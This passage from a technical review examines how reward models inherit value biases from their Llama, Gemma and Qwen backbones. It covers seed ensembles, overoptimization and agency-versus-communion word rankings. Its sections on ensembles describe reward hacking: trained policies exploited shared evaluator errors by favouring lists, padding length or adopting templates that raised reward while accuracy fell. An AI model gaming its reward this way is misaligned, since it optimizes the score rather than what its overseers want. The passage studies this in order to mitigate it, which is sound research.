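where $k_d$ generally grows with the coefficient that the feature had after pretraining. Features that mattered in pretraining are therefore cheap to use again. If two features always change together in the new data, minimizing this penalty divides the credit between them in proportion to $\sqrt{k_d}$, much as backbones A and B divided it between quality and warmth.

That approximation describes lazy training, in which the features barely change. With other starting weights, the network enters a "rich" regime, where it builds features for the new task and pretraining has less influence. Anguita and colleagues find a trade-off between reusing pretrained features and building new ones, although one intermediate regime both reuses pretrained features and refines them. They use squared-error loss, and their larger experiments used image classifiers and small Transformers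 trained on modular arithmetic, so their theory is only suggestive for reward models. Low learning rates and short training probably keep reward models closer to lazy training.

### Which features are easy for a pretrained model

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, describes an experiment by Refinetti and colleagues in which networks first learned differences between class averages, then correlations between inputs, and later subtler statistics. It also raises the possibility that networks only appear to favor simple patterns because they learn frequent patterns first, and frequent patterns happen to be simple.

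*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a learner minimizes the combined length of its rule and a description of whatever the rule fails to predict. With little data, a crude shortcut gives the shorter total. A complex feature can give a shorter total as data grows, but only if it predicts the labels better. In the toy case, quality and warmth predict the training labels equally well, so no amount of data would make the learner switch from the easier one.

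For a pretrained model, "simple" has to mean easy to extract from that model's own representation. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on text classification. The study was motivated by two findings about BERT, an early pretrained language model. Other researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's hidden states with more than 90 percent accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two share all their words. In the fine-tuning data, 90 percent of the examples with such overlap were labeled "entailment".

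"Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models" proposes that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends on the feature's extractability and on the share of training examples in which the misleading feature appears without the true one. Extractability is measured by the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who has the model's representations, with fewer bits meaning easier extraction. The examples with only the misleading feature correspond to preference pairs that separate the two features. In a synthetic task, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the misleading feature was the presence of a 2. When the true feature was equally easy to extract (the presence of a 1), the network made no errors once 0.1 percent of the training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the true feature was that the first and last numbers match, which took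 about a thousand times as many bits to extract, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large part of the training set contradicted it.

They then fine-tuned T5, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and a weaker model built on fixed word vectors to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Across 20 datasets, each pairing a true feature with a misleading one, the feature the models used had a statistically significant correlation with how easily the true feature could be extracted relative to the misleading one, and with the share of examples that contradicted the misleading one. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on data that fit a grammatical rule and a surface pattern equally well, and reached the compatible conclusion that pretraining can teach a model to prefer the grammatical rule, but only with abundant pretraining data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language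 Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to reinforcement learning.

None of these experiments involved a reward model, but their results should extend to preference data because the Bradley-Terry loss is ordinary classification applied to differences between responses. If two backbones make different properties easy to extract, training them on the same ambiguous labels should produce reward models that rely on different properties.

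### Reward models that differ only in a random seed

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of the starting weights, which a comparison of Llama and Gemma can't do because those models also differ in data, architecture and instruction tuning. The researchers pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text drawn from a common corpus. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

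Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. They used preference pairs for the first two tasks and, for the third, single examples labeled for whether one text follows from another. They also added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Without it, each reward model could add its own constant to its scores for each prompt, so a median or minimum across models would be meaningless.

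The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on held-out data similar to their training data. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on the Reddit pairs averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when used to pick the best of many new responses. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average sample. Reward models with the same pretraining seed but a different fine-tuning seed scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and those with a different pretraining seed scored it 1.68 points above. About half of the 0.53-point gain that did not carry over to models with a different pretraining seed was therefore specific to the pretraining run.

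Given the same 16 summaries, two reward models of that size chose the same one 57 percent of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40 percent if they did not. During reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between reward models fell as the policy trained. It fell most when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

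If reward models err in different ways, combining them should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built some ensembles from five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and others from five that shared a pretrained model but had different fine-tuning seeds. Each ensemble averaged its members' scores. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the response selected by best-of-n beat one from the starting policy, as judged by a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data. Best-of-n chose from 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

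| Task | Backbone size | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant dialogue | 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant dialogue | 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant dialogue | 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

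Ensembles built from different pretraining seeds did better in every row of the table, by one to four points. Google's PaLM 2, prompted to compare responses, served as a second judge that had not been trained on the preference data. By its judgments, the advantage held for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue. Both kinds beat single reward models.

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles mainly delayed overoptimization, the point at which a policy's reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. For Reddit summaries with 770-million-parameter reward models, weakening the drift penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger judge's score from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 with an ensemble averaged over fine-tuning seeds. With an ensemble averaged over pretraining seeds, the score rose from 1.85 to 2.04. At 220 million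 parameters, the score fell for the single model and both ensembles. At 3 billion, the two ensembles scored about the same at the weakest penalty, 2.36 and 2.37, while a single model scored 1.73. Eisenstein and colleagues also plotted the scores against the policy's drift from its starting point, and they judge the pretraining-seed ensembles consistently better on that comparison.

No ensemble removed the errors its members shared. The assistant policy increasingly answered in lists, which made up about half of its outputs under the pretraining-seed ensemble and under three of that ensemble's five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer opportunities for factual errors.

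Lists are the most interesting case for inherited bias because the raters showed no visible preference for them. About 8 percent of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. By contrast, the labels slightly favoured length and copying, and training amplified both. The reward models' preference for lists may have come from the common pretraining corpus, the T5 architecture, or some property of the preference data that tends to accompany lists. The experiment does not distinguish between these sources because all 25 reward models shared all three.

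### What later ensembles found

The details of this work are now dated. Its largest trainable backbone had 3 billion parameters, and few developers can afford to pretrain a model five times. Most ensembles since then have used a single pretrained model.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion using ensembles whose members differed only in the random initialization of the reward head and the order of the data. They built reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on the Pythia models and used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. With 25 percent of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among people, the ensembles improved best-of-n results by up to about 75 percent. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement,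 removed overoptimization in best-of-n selection, while reinforcement learning also needed a small drift penalty. The design accounts for some of the optimism, because any bias the gold model shares with the reward models counts as quality.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave a single backbone three reward heads and used the lowest of the three scores. On 1.3-billion-parameter OPT models, this did about as well as three complete reward models while using less compute. The result also suggests that reward models built from the same pretrained model vary little more than heads sharing one backbone. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted overoptimization better than ensembles of linear heads.

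Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic behind the limit. If $J$ reward models each have errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts it only to 0.6, and adding more models can't take it below 0.5. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal an error they share, because the scores would be the same if that error were part of true quality. Ten heads trained on backbone A would all reward $q + 9m$ and agree about every response, apart from small differences caused by their random starting weights.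 Averaging would remove those differences but leave the ninefold weight on warmth.

Mixing model families should make the evaluators' errors less correlated, but it may not be enough to stop a policy from exploiting the errors they share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a Qwen model on mathematics with a reward averaged over four prompted evaluators (the Qwen model itself, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy on grade-school problems improved early and then fell while the reward kept climbing, because the policy had found reasoning templates that most of the evaluators rated highly. Three of the four evaluators stayed frozen, so any errors those three share must come from their earlier training or from the prompt.

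### Seeds and families

Black and colleagues coined the term model multiplicity in 2022 for models that perform alike on a benchmark but behave differently on individual inputs. The T5 reward models are an example. Their differences change unpredictably with the random seed, and averaging over enough seeds removes them. Christian and colleagues argue that the differences between Llama and Gemma reward models are systematic, because they recur in the same direction across minor versions of each family and across model sizes that span two orders of magnitude. Averaging over any number of Llama reward models would therefore not remove the bias they share.

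The seed experiment shows how far apart two reward models can be even when their backbones share a corpus, an architecture and a training recipe. If one Llama reward model and one Gemma reward model disagree about a set of responses, their disagreement might be no larger than the one between two such models. A claim about model families therefore needs several reward models from each family, and ideally several pretraining runs. Meta and Google each release one pretrained model per size and version, so researchers have to use other sizes and versions as substitutes for repeated runs, as Christian and colleagues did before retraining on Llama, Gemma and Qwen with identical labels. Those releases share much of their data and engineering. A bias that recurs in all of them is therefore a property of the family, but it could come from the web text, the tokenizer, the instruction tuning or something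 else they have in common.

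## Value differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma

Several developers have released some reward models built on Llama and others built on Gemma, so researchers can compare the two families using more than one model from each. A group at the University of Oxford did this in two studies of the same ten reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to find a reward model's highest- and lowest-rated answers to a question. In 2026, Christian and colleagues combined this method with psychologists' word lists to measure which human values each family's reward models rate highly.

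### Scoring every one-word answer

Exhaustive token search uses a reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as the full response to a question that one token can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, including word fragments, pieces of computer code, emoji and words in many languages. Sorting the scores gives the model's best and worst one-token answers. Searching longer answers this way is impractical, since Llama 3 has more than 16 billion possible two-token answers.

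Christian and colleagues took nine of the reward models from the top twenty on RewardBench and added the best one with 2 billion parameters. The ten score on very different scales, with averages ranging from −30.4 to 16.6 over the tokens that the two families share, so the study compares the order of the tokens and not the scores. The table lists each model's three highest-scoring words for the "greatest thing ever" question, ignoring capital letters, leading spaces and control tokens. Models whose names begin alike come from the same developer. ("Sonder" is a recent coinage for the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own.)

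| Reward model | Backbone | Parameters | Highest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27B | love, joy, potential |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Gemma 2 | 27B | love, joy, happiness |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27B | love, life, joy |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Gemma 2 | 2B | love, felicity, sonder |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8B | love, life, happiness |
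| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 | 8B | life, love, disputed |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 | 8B | love, subjective, life |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Llama 3.2 | 3B | freedom, love, life |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8B | love, life, happiness |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 | 8B | love, happiness, life |

"Love" is the highest-scoring token in all four Gemma models and in four of the six Llama models. "Freedom" separates the families better, since it is among the twenty highest-scoring tokens in three Llama models and no Gemma models.

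Both studies illustrate the difference between the families with GRM-Gemma2-2B, which scores "Love" highest, and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which scores "Freedom" highest. The same developer trained both models on the same preference data. The Llama model gives the token "Freedom" 3.27 and "Love" 2.67. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap predicts that a rater would choose "Freedom" 64 percent of the time, which is not far from even. The Gemma model gives "Love" 4.28 and "Freedom" less than 3.86, so it predicts that a rater would choose "Love" at least 60 percent of the time.

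The pair may also be an extreme case. GRM-Llama3-8B, by the same developer, ranks "love" first. It is a Generalizable Reward Model, whose training includes a term that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think this might make inherited biases persist more strongly.

The two GRM models also differ in their lowest-rated tokens, which are mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma model and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama model. Christian and colleagues suggest that the Gemma pattern reflects training for harmlessness and the Llama pattern training for helpfulness. Both models had the same preference data, so the difference more likely comes from the backbone, or from chance differences between the two training runs, than from that data.

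Two of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma reward models, from different developers, rank the same twelve tokens highest and in the same order. All twelve are spellings of "love" and "joy". A shared backbone could produce this, but so could overlapping preference data, which reward-model developers often document poorly.

### How much of the disagreement the backbone explains

To measure how alike two reward models are, Christian and colleagues computed Kendall's τ for each pair. This is the proportion of token pairs the models rank in the same order, minus the proportion they rank in opposite orders. They then used regression to see how well four facts about a pair of models predict its τ: whether they share a backbone family, whether they share a developer, how close they are in size, and how close they are in RewardBench rank.

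In the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues report that the choice of backbone accounts for 27 percent of the variance in token-rank differences between the ten models. That figure seems to come from a regression with the backbone as the only predictor. Each of the four predictors was significant by itself, so their shares overlap and can't be added. When the 2025 study put all four into one regression, RewardBench rank accounted for nearly all of the explained variance, and the backbone was significant only at p < .10. The best-fitting regression kept rank (coefficient 0.69) and backbone (0.05) and explained 80 percent of the variance.

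The backbone may have more than the minor influence that the second result suggests, because a model's rank nearly identifies its backbone in this sample. The three large Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, the three Llama 3.1 models 10th to 12th, the other three Llama models 17th, 19th and 20th, and the small Gemma model 31st. Any two models within four places of each other belong to the same family. The regression measured closeness in rank as one divided by one plus the difference in rank, which is 0.5 for models with adjacent ranks and less than 0.1 for models ten or more places apart. The rank predictor is therefore high only for pairs that share a family.

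The regression can't show whether two such models agree because they are about equally good or because they share a backbone. The 27 percent may include effects of size and quality, and the coefficient of 0.05 may leave out much of the backbone's effect. The ten models also yield only 45 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in nine of them.

### Agency and communion

A single highly rated word is weak evidence that a reward model favours a value, so Christian and colleagues (2026) scored whole categories of words from two dictionaries that psychologists developed to detect values in text. The Big Two dictionary separates words about agency, or pursuing individual goals ("success", "ability", "freedom"), from words about communion, or forming and keeping relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). It stores word stems, which the researchers completed by hand because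 automatic completion turns "win" into "winter". The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2 covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

The researchers also replaced the three questions of the 2025 study with 54, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half combined three adjectives (such as "greatest", "best" and "most good"), three scope phrases ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of requesting a single word. For each reward model and question, they ranked the dictionary words by score and took the median rank of each category. They then used a regression, with data grouped by reward model, to estimate how the backbone family changed those medians.

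On the positive questions, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma reward models did. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, which asked for the worst thing. The interaction between word category, backbone and question type was significant (p < .001), as was each follow-up comparison (p < .01).

As answers to "What is the worst thing ever?", communion words rank lower in Gemma reward models than in Llama ones. This reversal shows that the scores depend on the question. If Gemma models gave these words high scores in any context, perhaps because the words are common, the words would rank high here too.

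The effect is moderate, and the two families overlap a lot. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from the family with the higher average would exceed one from the other family about 61 percent of the time.

Llama models favor agency only in comparison with Gemma models. For the tokens that both vocabularies contain, Christian and colleagues counted how many of each model's ten best answers belonged to each category. Gemma models averaged 5 communion tokens and no agency tokens, while Llama models averaged 3.67 communion tokens and 2.33 agency tokens.

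Christian and colleagues infer from the top ten that the bias would reach language models trained against these scores. That is plausible, but they did not train a policy to check. The result would also depend on the policy's starting probabilities, which may differ by far more than the rewards do on a one-word question. The 2025 paper makes a weaker claim, leaving open how the biases would interact with the starting model and the penalty for drifting from it.

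The results for the five moral foundations were less consistent. On the positive questions, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, all at p < .001. On the negative questions, only the difference for care reversed as expected. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing. The fairness difference on the negative questions was not significant at p = .00125, the threshold corrected for multiple comparisons.

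The differences on those three foundations may therefore not reflect values. A Llama reward model that scores "authority" words higher whatever the question is may be reacting to a property of the words, such as formality, rather than rating authority as good. Of the seven categories in the two dictionaries, agency, communion and care showed the pattern expected from a difference in values.

The p-values are a poor guide to how confident one can be that the families differ. A permutation test shuffles the family labels and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real one. There are only 210 ways to label four of the ten models as Gemma, so a test that shuffled whole models could not give a p-value below 1/210, or about 0.005. The reported values below .001 mean that the tests treated a model's answers to different questions as separate observations. Those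 questions are rewordings of each other, so a small p-value mostly shows that the ten models behave consistently when the wording changes. The main regression groups the data by reward model, which should at least partly guard against this problem.

### The same difference in the language models

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already exist in the language models they start from. Christian and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the backbones of the two GRM models that disagreed about "Love" and "Freedom". They asked the same 54 questions, but instead of a reward they recorded the log-probability each language model gave to each of 82 Big Two nouns as the next token. These were the lowercase nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

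The instruction-tuned versions differed in the same way as the reward models. Llama ranked agency nouns higher on positive questions, Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and both differences reversed on negative questions. In an analysis of variance, the interaction explained about 22 percent of the variance that the other effects left unexplained (F(1, 208) = 58.3). In the versions without instruction tuning, it explained about 17 percent (F(1, 208) = 43.2).

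The 208 degrees of freedom in brackets indicate that the observations were medians, one for each combination of model, word category and question. Two models, two categories and 54 questions give 216 medians, and estimating eight group averages leaves 208. The test therefore shows that these two language models differ reliably across wordings of the question. It can't show that Llama and Gemma models differ in general, because it includes only one model from each family.

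In the appendix of their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues list the Gemma models' most probable next tokens for the "greatest thing ever" question. For the pretrained Gemma 2 2B, these are words that could begin almost any reply, such as "The", "A", "I" and "What", and "Love" is not among the top twenty. For the instruction-tuned version, "Love" is first, followed (after a formatting symbol) by "Life", "Hope" and "Connection". For the larger Gemma 2 27B, "Love" is first even before instruction tuning.

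Some of this change is only a matter of format, since a pretrained model has not learned to answer in one word when told to. Still, the change qualifies the claim that the bias begins in pretraining. The pretrained 2B model already favors communion nouns over agency nouns more than Llama does, but its strong tendency to answer "Love" appears only after instruction tuning. Developers build reward models from the instruction-tuned version, so the reward models inherit both tendencies.

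### One language model as the reward-trained version of another

The log-probabilities cover only a fixed list of nouns. To search the whole vocabulary for the largest differences between two language models, as exhaustive token search does for a reward model, Christian and colleagues used the implicit reward. This is the scaled logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for a response. It normally compares a model with the one it was trained from, but the formula for the optimal policy allows the two models to be unrelated. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the trained one, the log-ratio gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Llama was not trained this way, but the log-ratio expresses the difference between the two models in the same form as a reward model's scores.

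The raw log-ratio works badly in practice because of very improbable tokens. Suppose Gemma gives some fragment of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a million. The log-ratio is 13.8, although neither model would ever produce the fragment. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the log-ratio is only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore weight each token by its average probability under the two models and call the result the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

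$$\text{MWLR}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the first model's probability for the token and $q$ the second's. The code fragment now scores 0.000007 and "Freedom" scores 0.48.

To check that the measure detects a change in values, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive questions with ten words from the authority list, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They paired each word with 36 questions and trained the model on these 360 examples 50 times. The trained model answered nine new questions with one of the ten words every time. The researchers then compared it with the original Gemma using eight candidate measures. When the test used the same chat format as the training, four measures, including the mixture-weighted log-ratio, placed all ten words in their top ten. In a different format, the mixture-weighted log-ratio and one other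 measure did equally well. The researchers chose the mixture-weighted log-ratio because swapping the two models reverses its ranking exactly.

The planted change was very strong, so the check shows that the measure finds a large shift and ignores unrelated words, but it is weaker evidence about small differences in values. On the "greatest thing ever" question, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were compared across the 85,517 tokens they share. "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50, making it the token most characteristic of Llama. "Love" was second from the bottom at −0.39, above only a formatting symbol. The researchers had not restricted the search to value words, so agency and communion may be among the largest differences between the two models, at least on this question. The rest of the list is less clear-cut, since "Friend", which could be the start of "Friendship", was sixth on the Llama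 side, and "Change" was on the Gemma side.

Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pairing of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model of 1 to 70 billion parameters with a Gemma 2 model of 2 to 27 billion, 21 pairs in all. In every pair, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. "Freedom" was among the highest-scoring tokens in 17 pairs. The gap between the two grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model.

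The agreement in direction is good evidence that the difference is between the model families rather than just particular models. But the 21 comparisons involve only ten language models, one question, and two words already identified in the earlier results.

The growth with size is less convincing, because the measure can rise without any change in what the models prefer. If Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.76 when Gemma gives it 1 in 100 and 1.66 when Gemma gives it 1 in 10,000, though Gemma rarely outputs "Freedom" in either case. Against Llama 3.2 3B, the score of "Freedom" rises from 0.50 to 0.83 to 1.29 as the Gemma model grows from 2 to 9 to 27 billion parameters, while that of "Love" moves from −0.39 to −0.62 to −0.64. The same pattern would appear if larger Gemma models simply put more probability on "Love" and so less on everything else.

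The trained reward models and the language models without reward training lean toward the same values. This is informative because Razin and colleagues found that reward heads and implicit rewards can generalize quite differently.

### Other explanations for the difference

No Gemma reward model in the sample is the same size as a Llama one, so size could explain some of the differences attributed to the backbone. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and the fourth has 2 billion, while five of the six Llama models have 8 billion and the sixth has 3 billion. Christian and colleagues reply that the difference between the Llama and Gemma language models appears at every size from 1 to 70 billion parameters. This is a good answer, particularly because the log-probability test compared models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, but size could still affect how large the difference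 between the reward models is.

Differences in developers and preference data are a smaller worry. Three of the five developers released reward models on both families, so developers' habits can't fully explain the difference, though the other two released only Llama models. Some of the preference data also overlaps, since the GRM models were trained on Skywork's pairs as well as other sets. Training on the same pairs should make reward models from different families more alike, so overlap across families would more often hide a backbone effect than create one. Overlap within a family could exaggerate the effect. The researchers made a cleaner comparison in their own training runs by holding the labels fixed.

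The 54 questions show that the wording matters little, but they give only limited support to Christian and colleagues' claim that the results generalize beyond the three questions used in 2025, because they all ask for the best or worst thing in general. None asks a reward model to judge advice to someone choosing between a promotion and time with family, where a leaning toward agency or communion would have practical consequences.

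One-word answers are also very different from the multi-sentence replies that preference pairs usually contain. Exhaustive token search may therefore measure the inherited difference where it is largest, and the same reward models could differ less on ordinary answers.

Christian and colleagues reply that longer answers reproduce the one-token patterns, citing a search in the 2025 paper. The search used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise a score. It found answers of a few tokens, such as "LIFE" and "LOVE" surrounded by formatting symbols, that scored about 9 points, while the best single token scored 4.6. But the 2025 paper names only one reward model in connection with the search, GRM-Gemma2-2B. Results from one Gemma model can show that longer answers resemble shorter ones, but not that Llama and Gemma models still differ on longer answers.

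Another experiment in the 2025 study offers limited evidence on slightly longer answers. Christian and colleagues had the ten reward models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts, with names averaging two words, as answers to a question about the greatest one. "Unconditional love" came first for five models. Four others had different favourites, including "Compassion" for a Gemma model and "Sports bra" for a Llama model. That leaves at most two Gemma models among the five, so at least three were Llama models. The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" at the top did not carry over, though the families might still differ further down the list.

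Both studies come from largely the same team and use the same ten reward models, so the 2026 results don't independently replicate those of 2025. All ten reward models use backbones released in 2024. The closest outside support that Christian and colleagues cite is concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, who followed value trade-offs in language models through training with human feedback and also found a lasting effect of the starting model. That work studied the models being trained with the reward, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models.

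The last step, from the language models back to pretraining, is the least secure. Christian and colleagues write that their work "identifies pretraining as the source" of the bias. Their evidence is that the same pattern appears in the pretrained, instruction-tuned and reward models, which makes it unlikely that preference labels created the difference. But neither study varied the pretraining text or anything else that differs between the two families, so the text is only one possible cause.

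Released models would allow one further check. If reward models inherit their leanings from their backbones, a backbone with a stronger communion tilt should yield a reward model with a stronger one. The noun test covered the backbones of only two of the ten reward models, and the 21 pairs covered two words. The present sample could hardly settle the matter, because it includes only one Gemma reward model below 27 billion parameters. Showing that pretraining text is the cause would require pretraining models that differ only in their text and building reward models on them with the same labels, much as Eisenstein and colleagues did for random seeds.

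## How much of the inherited bias preference training removes

The ten released reward models differ in size, developer and preference data as well as in backbone. To vary only the backbone, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models and tracked how the rankings of agency and communion words changed during training. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and added Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B in an exploratory extension.

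### The training runs

Every run used the Bradley-Terry loss, two passes over the data, batches of 16 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The researchers left the backbone's original weights alone and trained a LoRA adapter, which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns, and training adjusts only these two matrices. The runs used $r = 32$ and $\alpha = 64$. The adapter can therefore change how a layer responds to at most 32 independent directions of its input, out of a few thousand.

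The labels came from two collections with no pairs in common. The researchers used all of Skywork v0.2, which has about 77,000 pairs, and subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, which has about 850,000. They trained three backbones on each of these five sets, producing 15 reward models. They saved a snapshot of each model every 1,000 steps (batches) and used it to score every token in the model's vocabulary. They plot the results for a single question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", whereas their comparison of released models used 54 questions.

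### What changes during a run

On the Skywork pairs, the Llama reward model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma one did, and communion words lower. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four snapshots, but it never closed. The ranks of both categories settled about a third of the way through the 9,578-step run, before the models had seen every pair once, since a single pass takes about 4,800 steps.

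The "start" is step 1,000, when each model had trained on 16,000 pairs. A snapshot at step 0 would be uninformative because a random reward head does not consistently favor either category. The widest gap therefore comes from both the backbone and the first labels, as in the toy example where identical pairs pushed two heads toward different features.

The words that moved furthest between step 1,000 and the end mostly moved in the direction that narrows the gap. The Gemma model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers". The Llama model raised "compromises", "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". These individual words are weaker evidence that the models converged than the narrowing gap between whole categories. Communion words started high in the Gemma model, so they had more room to fall than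 to rise, and the largest movers would tend to move this way even if the ranks had drifted at random.

The rest of the vocabulary took longer to settle. The researchers computed Kendall's τ between each snapshot's ranking of the tokens and the final ranking. At step 4,000 it was about 0.85 for the Gemma and Qwen models and 0.75 for the Llama model. A τ of 0.75 means that one in eight pairs of tokens had a different order in the final ranking. Agency and communion words, as groups, stayed roughly where they were after that step.

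The table lists the highest-scoring tokens in the three Skywork runs, with variants in capitalization or spacing merged.

| Backbone | Step 1,000 | Step 9,578 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | sonder, starlight, Stardust | Wonder, sonder, Possibility |
| Llama 3.2 3B | imagination, curiosity, unlimited, satisfying | groot, LOVE, .SUCCESS, LIFE, imagination |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Instruction, Giving, Learning, Information, Understanding | ERCHANTABILITY, Create, Learning, help, Creators |

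"ERCHANTABILITY" is most of "merchantability", a word that appears in software licences. "Freedom" is absent, and "LOVE" is among the top five for the Llama model but not for the Gemma model, the opposite of what the two GRM models would suggest. The controlled runs reproduce the difference between the families across the word lists, but not the contrast at the top of the ranking. This limits what they imply for a policy, because reinforcement learning pushes a policy hardest toward the top.

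### How many pairs it takes

The gap between the Llama and Gemma models at the end of training was smaller when they had trained on more preference pairs. Whether the pairs came from Skywork or Unified Feedback made little difference. Christian and colleagues conclude that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap between these two backbones.

That threshold is based on few runs. Only one training set, the 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, is larger than 100,000, and the next largest comes from the other collection. Each combination of backbone and training set was run once, with a fixed seed. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap itself, which has the same direction across several training sets. But T5 reward models fine-tuned with different seeds disagree with each other, which suggests that chance could explain part of the change in the gap from 77,000 pairs to 106,000.

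Every run made two passes over its pairs with the same batch size, so runs with more pairs also trained for more steps, from about 1,600 for the smallest set to about 13,000 for the largest. A longer run on fewer pairs might have narrowed the gap as much, though the Skywork run makes this less likely, because its second pass barely changed the gap. But that plateau is hard to reconcile with the threshold. If the ranks settle within 4,000 steps, it is unclear why a run of 13,000 steps should bring the models closer together than one of 9,578. A learning rate that shrinks over the run would explain it, since a longer run would spend more steps at a high rate. A difference between the two collections, or the seed, would also explain it.

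There is little reason to expect the figure of 100,000 to hold for other biases, because the result depends on the number of separating pairs, as in the toy example. If one pair in a thousand makes raters choose between an answer about personal success and an answer about relationships, 100,000 pairs contain a hundred such choices. Ordinary chat data will contain far more separating pairs for some biases and almost none for others. Christian and colleagues also note that they tested only two dimensions of value and that removing biases on many dimensions at once may take more data.

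### Where the gap stayed open

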